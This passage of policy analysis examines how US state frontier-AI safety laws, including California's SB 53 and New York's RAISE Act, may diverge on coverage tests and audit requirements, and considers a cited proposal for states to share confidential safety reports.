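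Companies have more reason to worry about future laws, because nothing requires the states to keep them aligned. New York copied California's revenue test in March, but by October two of its legislators were proposing a test based on spending, which would also cover well-funded companies with no sales. Requirements for outside checks could diverge too. A large developer might need a verifier certified in California, an examiner licensed in New York and an auditor for Illinois to review the same framework.

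The states could avoid much of this by accepting each other's work. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing would let a state with few experts learn from New York's reports, but it would save companies effort only if the other states also agreed to count a report to New York as a report to them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act allows that now, since each accepts only a federal standard as a substitute for its own incident reporting rule.
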